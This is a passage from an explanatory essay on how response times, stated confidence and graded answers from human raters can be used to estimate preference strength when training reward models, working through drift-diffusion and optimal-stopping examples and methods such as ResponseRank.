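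So far the boundary has not depended on how hard the problem is. Gonçalves works out what happens when people adjust it. He measures complexity as κ = σ/μ, the ratio of noise to signal. If people do not adjust their stopping rule to complexity, more complex problems take longer, under mild conditions. If they recognise the complexity in advance and stop at the best moment, the mean time first rises with complexity and then falls.

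As a problem becomes more complex, the chooser learns more slowly, which lengthens the decision. Further thought also becomes less valuable, so she settles for less certainty, which shortens it. In very complex problems the second effect is stronger.

The symmetric case of his model shows the size of these effects. Time costs the chooser h per second, and δ again stands for the stakes. She stops when the logarithm of the odds in favour of one option reaches L, where

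δ / (hκ²) = 2L + e^L − e^(−L).

She is then right with probability F(L), where F is the logistic function, and takes κ²L[2F(L) − 1]/2 on average. The stakes and the cost of time are the same throughout the table.

| Complexity κ, relative to the first row | Accuracy | Mean time, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 2.2 |
| 5.5 | 62% | 0.97 |

She spends about as long on the problem she nearly always gets right as on the one where she does little better than chance. If she insisted on 98% certainty every time, the hardest problem would take her about 31 times as long as the easiest.

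Gonçalves suggests how to tell whether longer response times indicate harder problems. Sometimes the feature that makes a problem hard also determines the answer, as when people judge which of two close numbers is larger. They can't notice the difficulty without finding the answer, so longer times probably indicate harder problems. In other tasks, such as comparing two sums with many terms, people can see the difficulty in advance. Proofs seem to resemble the sums, since a rater can see a proof's length before she knows whether it is right. Gonçalves cites experiments on lotteries, auctions and other tasks that found a non-monotone relation between difficulty and response time.

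Differences in response time between raters are just as ambiguous. In an extension of the model, more able people are faster on simple problems but slower on complex ones, where less able people give up sooner. A developer who discards the slowest raters might therefore lose the best judges of complex material such as proofs.

Optimal stopping gives the analyst another way to interpret the same data. If raters know the stakes and the complexity of each pair, and value their time equally in every pair, then the choice frequency determines L, the mean time determines κ, and the formula above determines δ/h. She can therefore infer the relative stakes of two pairs. If they have the same choice frequency but one takes four times as long, the slower pair has four times the stakes, whereas under a common boundary the same data would mean that its drift was a quarter as large.

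Suppose raters of the maths answers take an average of 5 seconds to choose between B and A, and 60 seconds to choose between C and A. Combining these times with the original frequencies of 88% and 62% gives the following estimates.

| Assumption | C's lead over A, relative to B's |
|---|---|
| Same boundary for both pairs | 0.03 |
| Same noise for both pairs | 0.08 |
| Optimal stopping, same cost of time | 27 |
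| True value in the example | 4 |

Choices alone gave an estimate of 0.25, assuming equal difficulty. Adding response times makes this estimate worse under a common boundary or common noise, and leads to an error in the other direction under optimal stopping. For optimal stopping to give 4, raters would have to take 1.8 times as long over C against A, not twelve times. Optimal stopping also requires the surprising assumption that raters know how much better one answer is without knowing which one is better.

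Reading time makes these estimates even less reliable. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer point out that researchers will need to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they need to read the information. A rater may spend most of the 60 seconds reading the proofs.

### Asking how sure people are

The analyst could also ask raters how confident they are in their choices. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call a person's uncertainty about which action is best for her *cognitive uncertainty*. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, they measured and manipulated it in choices between earlier and later payments. They argue that people who are unsure treat different delays as partly alike.

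Someone who discounts money by 1% a month, but is unsure how to weigh delays, might treat a delay of one month as if it were three and a delay of twelve months as if it were ten. She would discount by 3% for one month but by only about 0.8% a month over the year. An analyst who ignored her uncertainty would conclude that she is very impatient over short periods. Enke and Graeber report that cognitive uncertainty helps explain both this pattern and why people's choices over time often violate transitivity.

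Their findings suggest that people are somewhat aware of when their choices are noisy. It is less clear whether people can tell a hard comparison from a close one, because either can leave them unsure which option is best.

In principle, stated confidence could tell a hard comparison from a weak preference. The rater from the last section expects leads with a spread of 4 and discounts her noisy impressions accordingly. The noise has a spread of 12.8 in the hard comparison, where C leads by 4, and 1.6 in the weak preference, where C leads by 0.5. The table shows the median confidence she would report in each case, where confidence is the probability she gives to having picked the better answer.

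| Explanation | Picks C | Calls C better by at least 1, taking impressions at face value | Calls C better by at least 1, after discounting | Confidence after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparison | 62% | 59% | 29% | 58% |
| Weak preference | 62% | 38% | 34% | 74% |

Stated confidence separates the two cases better than stated strength. In the hard comparison, she knows her impression is unreliable, so she is barely more confident than if she had guessed. In the weak preference, her impressions are fairly accurate, so she is more confident. She is overconfident about this pair because she doesn't know it is unusually close. Asking her for a range would also separate the cases, because her estimate of C's lead would have a standard deviation of 3.8 in the hard comparison and 1.5 in the weak preference.

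All this requires her to know how noisy her impressions are. A rater who can't follow a proof may not realise it. If she believed that the noise in the hard comparison had a spread of only 1.6, she would be almost certain of her answer most of the time, but would still choose C only 62% of the time. It would take repeated questions to show that she was both certain and inconsistent.

### Graded answers

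Many developers ask raters whether one answer is slightly or much better. If raters took their impressions at face value and used the same cut-off for every pair, their grades would separate value from difficulty. In the table, 59% of judgments would put C ahead by at least 1 under the hard comparison, compared with 38% under the weak preference. If the analyst knew the link function, she could solve for both unknowns, as she did with the bonus. But raters would then give their most extreme grades to the comparisons they understand least. Using a single chronometric function leads to the same odd prediction about speed. If raters discount their impressions instead, the figures are 29% and 34%, so the difference nearly disappears.

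Grades can even make a ranking less accurate. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that for a broad class of models, ranking options by their average grade produces more errors than ignoring the grades and counting wins, once there are enough judgments. In their models, the probability of a grade k, which is positive when the first option wins, is proportional to

exp(φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k)),

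where γ is the value difference, φ is an increasing function and ψ depends only on the size of the grade. Once we know which option won, γ no longer affects how large the grade is. The sizes are therefore pure noise.

For instance, suppose two thirds of all grades are "slightly better", counting as 1, and one third are "much better", counting as 2, whatever the pair. An analyst who averages the grades then needs about 13% more judgments to detect C's lead over A as reliably as one who only counts wins. Finer answers may therefore contain no more information than choices alone, but the example doesn't show that this is true of real grades, because Xu and colleagues assumed it in their model. They support their choice of model with data on basketball scores, film ratings and language models' answers, but these data show only that large margins are rarer than small ones.

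### Learning rewards from response times

Methods that learn preferences from response times need a rule for inferring the strength of a preference from the speed of the choice. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that people decide faster when the options differ more in value. The model has no term for decisions that are slow because the comparison is hard.

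*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) fits preferences by minimising tx²/2 − zx, where z records the choice, t is the response time and x is the predicted strength of preference. For a single judgment, the minimum is at x = z/t. If z is +1 or −1 and people judge a pair many times, the best x is wins minus losses, divided by the total time. In the drift-diffusion model, this approaches μ/a, the drift rate divided by the boundary, so values for different pairs are comparable only if the pairs have the same boundary.

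With the times above, 100 judgments of B against A would give 76 net wins in 500 seconds, or 0.152 per second. 100 judgments of C against A would give 24 net wins in 6,000 seconds, or 0.004 per second. An analyst who took these rates as value differences would conclude that a good layout is worth 38 times as much as a correct proof. When Echenique and colleagues applied their method to choices between payments at different dates, response times improved predictions. This is some evidence that speed is informative when all the comparisons are of the same kind.

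*ResponseRank*, a method published in December 2025, is designed to compare response times only where they are comparable. It divides the judgments into strata, such as all the judgments by one person. Within each stratum it ranks them from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't require a conversion from seconds to strength of preference.

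Take a stratum with two judgments, where the chosen answer should lead by s₁ in the faster one and s₂ in the slower one. The training maximises

[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which always comes last. Including this comparison rewards the model for predicting the right winner as well as the right order. With only one judgment in the stratum, the formula becomes e^(s) / (e^(s) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

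In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It also recovered the sizes of value differences better. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so most of it came from the times. But they had simulated the times so that larger value differences produced faster choices. The simulations included differences in speed between strata, but no pairs within a stratum that were slow for reasons unrelated to value.

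They then tried real data from MultiPref, in which 227 people judged language models' answers, with four judgments of each pair. Response times were a poor measure of preference strength, even when the researchers grouped the judgments by person and text length. They suggest that the other questions people answered about each pair may have lengthened the recorded times and obscured the relation between time and strength. Another possibility is that the texts differed in how hard they were to compare.

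Agreement between the four people worked much better as a measure of strength. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using people's own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

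The result for agreement is useful for training, but it doesn't mean that the method separates strength from difficulty, because the share of people who agree is an estimate of the choice frequency. In the maths example, raters agree more about B over A than about C over A, so the method would give B the larger lead, as Bradley–Terry does.

Response times of 5 and 60 seconds would have the same effect if both comparisons were in one stratum. A developer could avoid this by putting layout comparisons in one stratum and proof comparisons in another. She could then use the times to help rank one layout difference against another, but she could no longer use them to judge how much a good layout is worth relative to a correct proof.
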